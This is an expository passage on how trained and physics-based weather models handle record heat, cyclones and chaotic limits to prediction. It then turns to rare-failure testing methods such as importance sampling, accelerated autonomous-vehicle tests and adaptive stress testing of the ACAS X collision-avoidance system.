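Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compared two different kinds of forecast. As with the braking distances earlier, a model trained on squared error forecasts an average, which is less extreme than some of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so its forecast is one possible outcome and can be as extreme as real weather.

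Suppose a physical model's temperature forecast varies as much as the real temperature and has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both follow a bell curve. Multiplying each forecast departure from normal by 0.8 reduces the mean squared error by 10 percent. But on days that turn out to be 12 degrees warmer than normal, the original forecast averages 9.6 degrees above normal and the adjusted one only 7.7. The adjusted forecast contains the same information, but it is more accurate overall and less accurate on records, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found.

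This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Forecasts for the next day or two involve little uncertainty, so averaging over the possible outcomes should change them only slightly. Yet the gap between HRES and the trained models on record-breaking events was widest at short lead times. Part of the gap may come from the trained models' difficulty predicting values outside their training data, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

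### Ensembles and heat records

To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with other ensembles. They compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two trained Google ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

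They measured how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in an ensemble. They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. The last two columns below are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred, per record forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
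|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

In forecasts for London made 36 and 12 hours ahead during the July 2022 heatwave, every physics-based ensemble member predicted a lower temperature than the one observed, while the trained ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

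The physics-based ensemble's members were too close together, and the observed temperature was above all of them much more often than below all of them, so its high miss rate doesn't show that its equations can't produce record heat. A simple correction lowered the miss rate to that of the trained models, but it also made the ensemble forecast records too often. The trained models still had better Brier scores and better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often records were broken.

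The size of the trained models' advantage depends heavily on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The figures above use ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

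Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The trained ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52 percent of station records were hotter than every member of the trained ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based one. This may be partly because the forecasts are for whole grid cells, which smooth out local hot spots. Even so, anyone who needs the temperature at a particular site should expect either kind of ensemble to miss many records.

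The test covered one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Records were defined relative to 1979–2017. Google's engineers adjusted both trained models on operational data as well as ERA5, so if those data included later, warmer years, some of the "records" may have been within the range of the models' training data.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models generally still do better on record-breaking events. But almost all the studies of such events had tested models trained to minimise squared error, and the review excluded preprints, such as the one by Wessel and colleagues. The conclusion therefore applies mostly to an older kind of trained model. For heat, the newer evidence favours trained ensembles but comes from only one study so far.

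### Cyclone tracks and winds

The results for heat don't necessarily apply to cyclones. Air temperature changes gradually from place to place, so a model can get it nearly right without much fine detail, but a cyclone's strongest winds are in a narrow ring around its centre, which a coarse grid blurs.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cyclones from 2025. For about 90 percent of 41 storms, FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went. It was also better at locating the strongest winds. But at short and medium lead times it forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the ensemble's average error was under 10 percent. Emergency planners using FGN would therefore have a better idea of which stretch of coast is in danger,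 but might expect weaker winds than arrive.

The weak winds may come mainly from ERA5 itself, which underestimates cyclone winds, rather than from too few strong cyclones in the training data. A network that copied ERA5 perfectly would underestimate the winds too. Google's engineers had adjusted FGN on more detailed data, but the winds in its forecasts were still closer to those in ERA5. If ERA5 is the cause, adding more storms from it won't help much, and the engineers need better measurements of the storms they already have. FGN had learned that lower pressure goes with stronger winds, with a rank correlation of −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's data.

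The study covered only cyclones that formed, so it can't show how often the models forecast storms that never formed. The researchers also dropped 12 of the year's 53 storms from the track comparison because too few ensemble members contained recognisable versions of them.

A storm can also be rare because of the path it takes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's model on 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather's average position error was 13.5 percent smaller than that of ECMWF's model for the 83 typhoons with ordinary tracks, but 9.4 percent larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. Rarity alone does not seem to explain this difference, because Pangu-Weather's error was 32.9 percent smaller for the seven typhoons that moved in loops, which were rarer still.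 With so few storms, chance may explain some of this, but the researchers suggest that sudden turns depend more on the fine structure of the typhoon's core, which trained models represent poorly.

Messori and colleagues describe a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in forecasts of a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, trained models forecast the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in regular use, which moved it too slowly. But the trained models made the temperature change across the front far too gradual. The researchers suspect that these models got the timing right because most past fronts had moved at about that speed. If so, relying on typical behaviour would be a weakness with an unusually slow front.

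### How far this applies to cars, aircraft and power plants

The most transferable finding is that a model can lose its ability to handle the most dangerous events while its average scores stay the same. A company could run the same kind of test on a driving model by removing, say, all emergency vehicles from the training data and checking how the car responds to one. Retraining a large model is expensive, but the company would learn whether training on ordinary vehicles is enough for the model to handle emergency vehicles.

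The results also suggest that safety assessors should ask whether the training data contain events from any location that work in the same way and are at least as severe, rather than whether an event has happened before in a given place. A car company planning to operate in a town that has never had deep snow could reasonably use data from snowy places, because tyres lose their grip on snow for the same reasons everywhere.

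Transfer between places is probably less reliable for human behaviour than for weather. Air follows the same physical laws over Dubai as over Florida, but drivers in two cities may react differently to a broken traffic light. ERA5 also covers the whole planet over decades, while a company's driving records cover only the roads its cars have used. A similar event may have happened many times elsewhere without appearing in the company's data.

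Weather forecasters also have equations that describe the atmosphere well. Messori and colleagues report that combining trained and physics-based models brings some of the largest and most consistent improvements in forecasts of extremes. For the July 2023 floods in North China, for example, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a detailed regional physics-based model, which extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Engineers could try something similar for an aircraft's flight or a reactor's cooling, which physics describes well. They can also calculate a car's braking distance on a wet road, but they have no equation for whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

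These tests all concerned more extreme or unusual versions of things the models already forecast, such as temperature, wind, rain and storm paths. The flight plan that shut down the UK's system in 2023 was a new combination of ordinary features. Success in forecasting record heat is no evidence that a trained model would handle such a combination.

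## How chaos limits prediction, and what it leaves predictable

Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, whether they come from physical equations or a neural network. After about two weeks, a forecast of the exact weather is hardly better than the average for the time of year. This decline is caused by chaos, the growth of tiny differences in the starting state, so a longer record of past weather wouldn't stop it.

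### Lorenz's convection model

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of growth in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). He studied a layer of fluid that is warm at the bottom and cool at the top, which makes it turn over in a rolling current. He reduced its motion to just three equations with no randomness, so the same starting values always lead to the same future. When he ran the equations on a computer, the current reversed direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a repeating pattern.

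Lorenz showed that a system must be unstable if its variables stay within fixed limits and it never repeats itself. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its old path and go on repeating itself. Since it doesn't repeat, small differences must grow.

He also gave a simplified version that anyone can check by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below ½, and otherwise replaces it with twice its distance from 1. Starting from 0.310, this gives 0.620, 0.760, 0.480 and 0.960. Starting from 0.311, it gives 0.622, 0.756, 0.488 and 0.976. The gap starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step, so after eight steps the two numbers are 0.640 and 0.384. The growth then stops because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1, but by this point one sequence can no longer be used to predict the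 other.

Lorenz pointed out that someone who didn't know his three equations could still make forecasts. One of the variables rises to a peak on each circuit, and each peak almost exactly determines the next, so the forecaster could predict the next peak from a plot of past ones. These forecasts would be accurate for a few peaks and then fail, as would forecasts made with the exact equations, because neither forecaster knows the starting state perfectly.

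### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small starting error δ grows on average to about δe^(λt) after time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. In the doubling rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. In systems where λ is negative, small errors shrink.

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. The time T at which this happens satisfies δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

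T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or 0.35 per day, and the user can tolerate an error of 5 degrees. If the starting error is 0.1 degrees, the horizon is 11.3 days. Reducing the starting error tenfold, to 0.01 degrees, adds only (ln 10)/λ, or about 6.6 days, and another tenfold reduction adds the same amount. Without chaos, better measurement can extend the horizon much more. If a ship's steady speed is slightly uncertain, the error in its predicted position grows in proportion to time, so measuring the speed ten times more accurately makes the horizon ten times longer.

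The formula uses an average growth rate, but some states are much easier to predict than others. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that forecasters use an ensemble of forecasts to estimate how predictable the current state is. The atmosphere is relatively predictable when the ensemble's members stay close together rather than spreading apart quickly.

Lorenz's 1963 argument doesn't give the value of λ for the atmosphere. He wrote that the limit on prediction could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries. To estimate λ, researchers run a weather model twice from slightly different starting states and measure how fast the two forecasts separate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and others, who used a model in which errors doubled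 every five days.

The horizon also depends on what is being predicted. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024), the two-week limit traditionally refers to large-scale pressure patterns. A tropical cyclone's intensity is predictable for only one to three days once the storm has reached its peak stage, and rain from storm clouds is predictable for one or two days.

### Errors that spread from small scales

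According to the horizon formula, a sufficiently accurate measurement could extend a forecast to any length. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this might be impossible for the atmosphere, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. Errors in the position of a low-pressure system double in about three days, errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. The errors in the eddies then spread to the clouds, and from there to the whole system.

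Palmer illustrates this with a model that forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Its only errors come from motions smaller than its grid cells. Halving the size of the cells removes some of these errors, but those that remain are in smaller motions and grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total after any number of halvings is never more than

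7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

Whether the total is finite depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among large and small motions. A presentation from ECMWF (2017) takes the energy at each k to be proportional to k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given length, so a large k means small motions. The time an error takes to spread from one scale to motions twice as large is then proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). Each halving of the smallest scale therefore adds 2^(−(3−p)/2) times as much forecasting time as the one before. If p is less than 3, this factor is below 1 and the total is finite. Lorenz used p = 5/3, which gives a factor of 0.63, so Palmer's seven days could grow to about 19. If p is 3, every halving adds the same amount and the total has no limit.

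Measurements from aircraft suggest that p is close to 3 for large weather systems and close to 5/3 for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, so a finite limit would come from the smaller motions. But nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid flow, produce such a limit, and Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) call this an open question in *The real butterfly effect*. Their evidence for a limit comes from simulations and from the record of real forecasts.

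Even if the limit exists, something else may be holding forecasts back now. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that these errors, rather than errors that have spread up from the smallest motions, may often limit forecasts of storm-sized weather. If they are right, better measurements of large weather patterns would still improve forecasts. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate by Fuqing Zhang and others that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

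### Missing error growth in trained models

If small errors grow faster, forecasts that start very close together should separate quickly at first. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with the trained model Pangu-Weather and a physics-based model. They reduced a typical uncertainty in the starting state by a factor of 1,000. The differences between forecasts then grew very fast in the physics-based model, especially at high resolution, but slowly in Pangu-Weather.

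Selz and Craig later tested more trained models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026). Some again showed no rapid early error growth and no sign of a fundamental limit to prediction. Others did show rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, the tiny rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Trained models learn from data that leave out small motions and record the weather only every few hours, so the fastest error growth isn't in the data. To test this, they used another mathematical system that Lorenz devised, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design on versions of its output that varied in completeness. Networks trained on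 all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid error growth. A network trained on only the slow variables at long intervals had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true value.

But the networks with complete data were about seven times less accurate at forecasting the slow variables. A model that includes fast motions has to start them from slightly wrong values, and these errors spread. It is easier to leave the fast motions out and learn only their average effect on the slow variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is a major reason why trained weather models are so accurate.

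They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network produced useful forecasts of pressure patterns for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. They counted a forecast as useful until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal dropped to 0.6, a common threshold. Small differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, and the smallest grew fastest.

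The shorter range could simply come from accumulated errors, since the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast one day and each run adds its own error. Kieu had already found, with a simple network, that jumping straight to the target time gave better forecasts than many one-hour steps. But in the experiment with fast and slow variables, networks that had only the slow variables didn't develop the rapid growth even with the shortest possible step, so short steps alone don't seem to produce it. Accumulated errors could still account for part of the fall from 9.3 days to 2.0. The 1-hour network also produced more fine detail than its training data contained and could behave unphysically near the poles, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its rapid growth is the real effect.

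Another possible explanation is that training on squared error makes a model predict averages, which would smooth out small differences. The experiment counts against this too, because all 12 networks were trained on squared error, and small differences still grew rapidly in those with complete data.

Newer models generate a range of possible forecasts instead of an average. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, running 50 forecasts with each model from the same date in June 2021. At scales of 4,000 km and above, the spread of the four models' forecasts grew at a realistic rate, and errors moved from smaller to larger scales as expected.

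At about 400 km, the results are harder to interpret. The physics-based ensemble's spread was already as large as it could get when the forecasts began, so it stayed level. Three purely trained models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, started and stayed at a similar level, which is realistic but doesn't show whether they can reproduce the growth of much smaller errors. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, began with a much smaller spread, less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's. Its spread should have caught up quickly but didn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that trained models struggle to reproduce rapid early growth, but this evidence supports the conclusion most strongly for NeuralGCM, and the test covered only one starting date.

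The missing growth probably matters little for today's forecasts, because measurement errors are large enough that forecasts diverge at similar rates in trained and physics-based models. It could matter more if measurements improve, because the members of a trained ensemble might then stay too close together and make the forecast look more certain than it is.

### Tuned forecasts and the true limit

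Vonich and Hakim present apparent evidence for a much longer horizon. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what happened. Then they worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. This tuning reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts were measurably better than untuned ones for 33 days.

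These were forecasts of past events, and the tuning relied on knowing the outcome. In a chaotic system, it can be easy to find a starting state that leads to a known result. In Lorenz's doubling rule, for example, any chosen sequence of values above and below ½ has a starting number that produces it. Finding that number afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have measured it accurately enough beforehand.

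The tuning did more than copy the answer, since there were only about 1.6 percent as many starting values as numbers the forecast had to match. But some of the changes must have compensated for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the tuned starting states, its error fell by at most 21 percent, and the benefit peaked at four days. They also used a version of GraphCast with cells about 100 km wide, which leaves out the small motions in Lorenz's 1969 argument.

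The results therefore don't show that the real atmosphere is predictable a month ahead. The slow error growth in trained models isn't evidence against a two-week limit either, because the models had little chance to learn the faster growth from their data. The evidence for the limit comes mostly from physics-based simulations, which also have flaws. In some of the most detailed simulations, errors stop growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. The exact limit is still uncertain, but none of this work gives forecasters a way to predict a particular gust or thunderstorm weeks ahead.

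### Long-run frequencies

Chaos prevents long-range prediction of particular events, but not of how often they happen. For almost any starting number, Lorenz's doubling rule produces a value above 0.9 about 10 percent of the time in the long run. But someone who knows the starting number to only three decimal places can't tell whether the fiftieth value will be above 0.9.

Turbulence is similar. Lorenz noted in 1963 that its statistics often behave regularly even though its details do not. Aircraft designers don't know when a wing will meet a strong gust, but they can use measurements from many flights to estimate how often it will meet gusts of different strengths, and design the wing accordingly. The frequency of the most violent gusts is harder to estimate, for the same reasons as the frequency of record floods.

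### Feedback control

An aircraft also has to stay level in turbulence nobody has predicted. It can do this through feedback control, in which a computer or a person repeatedly measures how far the aircraft is from its intended path and corrects the deviation.

Suppose an aircraft is unstable, so that any deviation of its nose from the intended angle doubles every half-second. Without correction, the aircraft would keep pitching further in one direction, which isn't chaos, but the horizon formula still applies. If sensors measure the angle to within 0.1 degrees and a deviation of 10 degrees is dangerous, the horizon is about 3.3 seconds, so a forecast of where the nose will point in a minute would be useless.

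A control computer can keep an aircraft steady for hours without ever predicting more than a fraction of a second ahead. If it measures and corrects the aircraft's angle 50 times a second, a deviation grows by only about 3 percent between corrections. Each gust adds a new deviation, which the computer corrects once it has begun, so it doesn't need to know when the next gust will arrive.

Delay is a serious problem for feedback control. If a pilot took half a second to react, every deviation would double before the correction began, and late corrections can make the swings larger. Pilots therefore fly deliberately unstable fighters, such as the F-16, through computers. Feedback also fails if a gust is stronger than the control surfaces can counteract or if the measurements are wrong. In the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software was responding to a false sensor reading.

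Some decisions can't wait for feedback. An airline has to load enough fuel before a flight across an ocean because the crew can't correct a shortage halfway. The airline relies on forecasts and adds a reserve based on how often delays and diversions happen. The crew can check the weather again on the way. At the last point where they could still turn towards another airport, they need a forecast for only the next hour or two of flying, which is much easier to make than one for next week.

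### The argument from chaos to human pilots

People sometimes use chaos as a reason to distrust automation. In Mind Matters' *Does the Butterfly Effect Sharply Limit AI's Power?*, Brendan Dixon argues that weather, economies and traffic are inherently unpredictable, so AI systems will always fall short in their predictions. He concludes that we should use them only when we can check their results or have enough safeguards. Dixon doesn't discuss pilots, but his reasoning is close to an argument for keeping them:

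1. Flight involves chaotic processes.
2. No model can predict these processes far ahead.
3. Automation will therefore meet states that it did not foresee.
4. People handle unforeseen states better than automation does.
5. Aircraft should therefore have human pilots.

Aircraft fly through turbulence and around thunderstorms, which are both chaotic, but many of the things that can go wrong on a flight have little to do with chaos. Worn parts, software mistakes and misunderstood instructions can all cause an accident in calm air.

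Neither models nor people can predict chaotic processes far ahead. Lorenz concluded that, without exact knowledge of the present state, every method of forecasting must fail beyond some point. He reasoned that if the atmosphere were twice in states that no observer could tell apart, and different weather followed each time, no method of forecasting from those observations could be right both times. This also applies to the judgement of a pilot who remembers the first occasion.

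A defender of the argument could reply that pilots sometimes notice things that instruments miss, such as a cloud building quickly beside the route. Such observations reduce the starting error δ in the horizon formula. If errors in predicting the cloud's behaviour double every ten minutes, a pilot whose observations are ten times more accurate gains only about 33 minutes of warning. That might be enough to avoid the cloud, but adding a camera might give the automation the same advantage. A forecasting program may also have satellite images and measurements from other aircraft that the pilot can't see.

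The argument that unpredictability leads to unforeseen states relies on two meanings of "unforeseen". Nobody can foresee the exact time and strength of the next gust, but designers know that gusts happen and build automation to respond to them. A situation that no designer considered is a different problem and needn't involve chaos. The flight plan that stopped the UK's system in 2023, for example, would have caused the same failure every time. Chaos guarantees that automation will encounter states it did not predict in detail, but not that it will encounter states it can't handle.

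The argument could instead be that trained models lack error growth, so their forecasts may appear more certain than they should, and an experienced pilot might be more cautious. This is a reasonable case for checking trained forecasts, but a physics-based ensemble could also check them. A pilot's caution also helps only if it tends to come at the right times, which has to be measured.

People may handle unforeseen states better than automation does even if they are no better at predicting them, because someone who is surprised can still work out what is happening, change the plan or give up on the original destination. They may not do better in some emergencies, such as when the crew misunderstand the problem or have only seconds to act. The mathematics of chaos can't show which is more common. That requires evidence of how pilots and automation perform in unexpected situations, including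 cases where a pilot's intervention made things worse.

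## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can look for rare events in a simulator, a program that calculates how a system and its surroundings behave, instead of waiting for them to happen on real roads and flights. They can repeat the same drive thousands of times with different weather, traffic and faults, without risking injury. But if the simulator produces dangerous conditions only as often as they occur in reality, failures will be just as rare in simulation.

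### The cost of random simulation

Suppose a simulated car fails with probability p in each run. As with road deaths, the relative error in the estimate of p shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so a standard error of 10 percent requires 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs. At 30 seconds per run, 1,000 computers would need about five weeks to finish the test, and engineers would have to repeat it after every software update.

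### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian steps out and the road is icy. Each condition occurs in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, so both occur in one run in a million.

The testers alter the simulator so that each condition occurs in half of all runs. About 250 of 1,000 runs then have both conditions, and the car fails in all of them. The testers weight each failure by the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the altered simulator, which is (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 0.000004. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of runs gives an estimated failure rate of 250 × 0.000004/1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 5.5 percent of that estimate. A standard error of 10 percent would take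 only 300 runs, compared with 100 million in the unaltered simulator.

Suppose the car also fails in a way the testers haven't thought of. When low sun shines into its camera, it can't see a white lorry crossing a dry road with no pedestrian about. This happens in 9 out of a million drives, which raises the true failure rate to 10 in a million. The testers didn't change how often low sun or white lorries occur, but only a quarter of their runs now have a dry road and no pedestrian. The lorry failure therefore occurs in only about 2 runs per million, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 99.8 percent chance of missing it. The testers will probably report a rate of one in a million, give or take 5 percent, which is a tenth of the true rate.

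Repeating the test would probably give the same wrong answer. If a run included the lorry, its weight would be about 4, and the estimate would jump to about 0.4 percent, 400 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is right on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of occurring in the altered simulator, but the result of a single test is unreliable.

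*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes the ideal altered distribution, which would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. But testers would need to know p to construct this distribution, so in practice they search for one close to it.

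The search is harder for long drives, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios of true to altered probability at every step. If the true probability is 5 percent higher than the altered one at each of 250 steps, the weight is about 200,000. A few runs like that can dominate the estimate, and Liu and Feng say this noise is why such methods have been limited to short scenes.

### Accelerated driving tests

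O'Kelly and colleagues searched for failures with the cross-entropy method. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1 percent, makes similar conditions more common in the next batch, and repeats. They tested it on a simulated 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway with six cars. The system under test drove one, and neural networks trained to imitate human drivers drove the other five. After the search, the other cars tended to box in the test car, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster.

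Simulation guided by a search for failures produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. But the search also takes computing time. For the simpler of two driving systems, it used 500,000 runs before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. Using all 600,000 runs for random simulation would have given a more precise estimate for the rarest event, which occurred about once in 80,000 runs. The search was worthwhile for the other system, a camera-based network, because it took only 20,000 runs.

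*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains. In its simulator, the surrounding cars behave like ordinary traffic nearly all the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Leaving most steps unaltered limits how widely the weights vary. The researchers trained the network only on dangerous moments, which is the remedy for the curse of rarity described earlier.

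They counted the tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
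| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car responded to virtual traffic. The researchers didn't drive 25 million laps to check the result, so the simulated highway is better evidence that the method works. There, they ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results matched those tests on overall crash rate, crash types and impact speeds. On the urban track, a type of crash that occurs in one altered test in 1,000 would have only an 11 percent chance of appearing in 117 tests, and the margin of error wouldn't show that it was missing.

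Feng and colleagues also produced a real example of a badly chosen distribution. They trained one version of the network on data from the traffic it was generating. Crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They detected the error by comparing that rate with results from ordinary traffic, which a company testing a new car usually wouldn't have.

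### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Engineers who want to fix a system need to know how it fails as well as how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if the simulated events are adverse enough. Designers learn little from a crash in which an oncoming car swerves into your lane too late for you to react.

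*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision. The search program controls the random numbers that determine how the simulated pilots fly. At each step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' actions to its score. At the end, it adds a bonus if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (a near mid-air collision), and otherwise subtracts their closest distance.

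Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest score. For example, a failure that requires one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2 before the bonus. One that requires two manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 50, scores higher, at −7.8. The program uses the distance penalty to identify which unsuccessful attempts came closest, and devotes more of its runs to variations of those. The search doesn't require any information about how the collision-avoidance software works.

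The program simulated each of 100 encounters between two aircraft 2,000 times and found near collisions in 18 of the encounters. Several involved bad timing. In one, the software told a pilot to climb, but during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. For the remaining 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

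With three aircraft, the program found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and all three ended up with the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The search found a real flaw without information about where to look, but this isn't evidence that it finds flaws that experts have missed.

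Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. From 2,700 starting positions they found 28, compared with 39 in which only TCAS failed. Engineers could use the same method after a software update to look for situations that the old version handled better.

The 18 percent can't be read as a collision rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the program then searched for the worst outcome. They assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the instruction. They also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft, so some of the failures the search found are even rarer in practice than in the simulator.

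### Steering weather models towards extremes

Weather researchers have combined this kind of search with trained models. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 copies of a simplified physics-based climate model through July. At intervals, a fast trained model forecast which runs were heading for a heatwave, and the program duplicated the promising ones and stopped others. To keep the probabilities right, the program divided each duplicated run's weight among its copies, so if it split a run into four, each copy counted a quarter as much.

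They compared the results with 50,000 ordinary runs. The 400 steered runs gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method produced over 100 times as many examples with the same amount of computing. The gain in precision was smaller for France, peaking at about 25 times and falling to 10 times for the rarest events.

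An older version of the method duplicates whichever runs are currently hottest. Current temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks later, so this version missed many of the ways extreme heat can develop. Its estimates levelled off for heatwaves rarer than once in 100 years, as if the temperature had an upper limit. Without the 50,000 ordinary runs for comparison, a researcher might have accepted that false limit.

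The trained model on its own gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected about once in ten years. It could still guide the search because it only had to rank the runs, while the physics-based model calculated the temperatures. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether heatwaves in the climate model occur as often as real ones.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, create extreme storms without estimating their probability. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which headed north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have made it hit the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found these changes by working backwards through NeuralGCM, the part-physical, part-trained model mentioned earlier, and refining them 1,000 times. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, well below Sandy's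 940. None of 1,000 random changes to Fiona's starting weather produced anything similar. The same procedure also worked for four other hurricanes.

Vonich and Hakim used essentially this technique to tune forecasts of past weather, and in both cases some of the changes may exploit errors in the model. Finer versions of NeuralGCM produced nearly the same storm, but they share much of the original's design, and Hakim and Agrawal say the test should be repeated with traditional high-resolution models. The model's cells were also too large to represent the hurricane's core. An emergency planner could use such a storm to ask whether the flood defences would cope, but not to decide how much to spend on them compared with other risks.

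### Learned driving simulators

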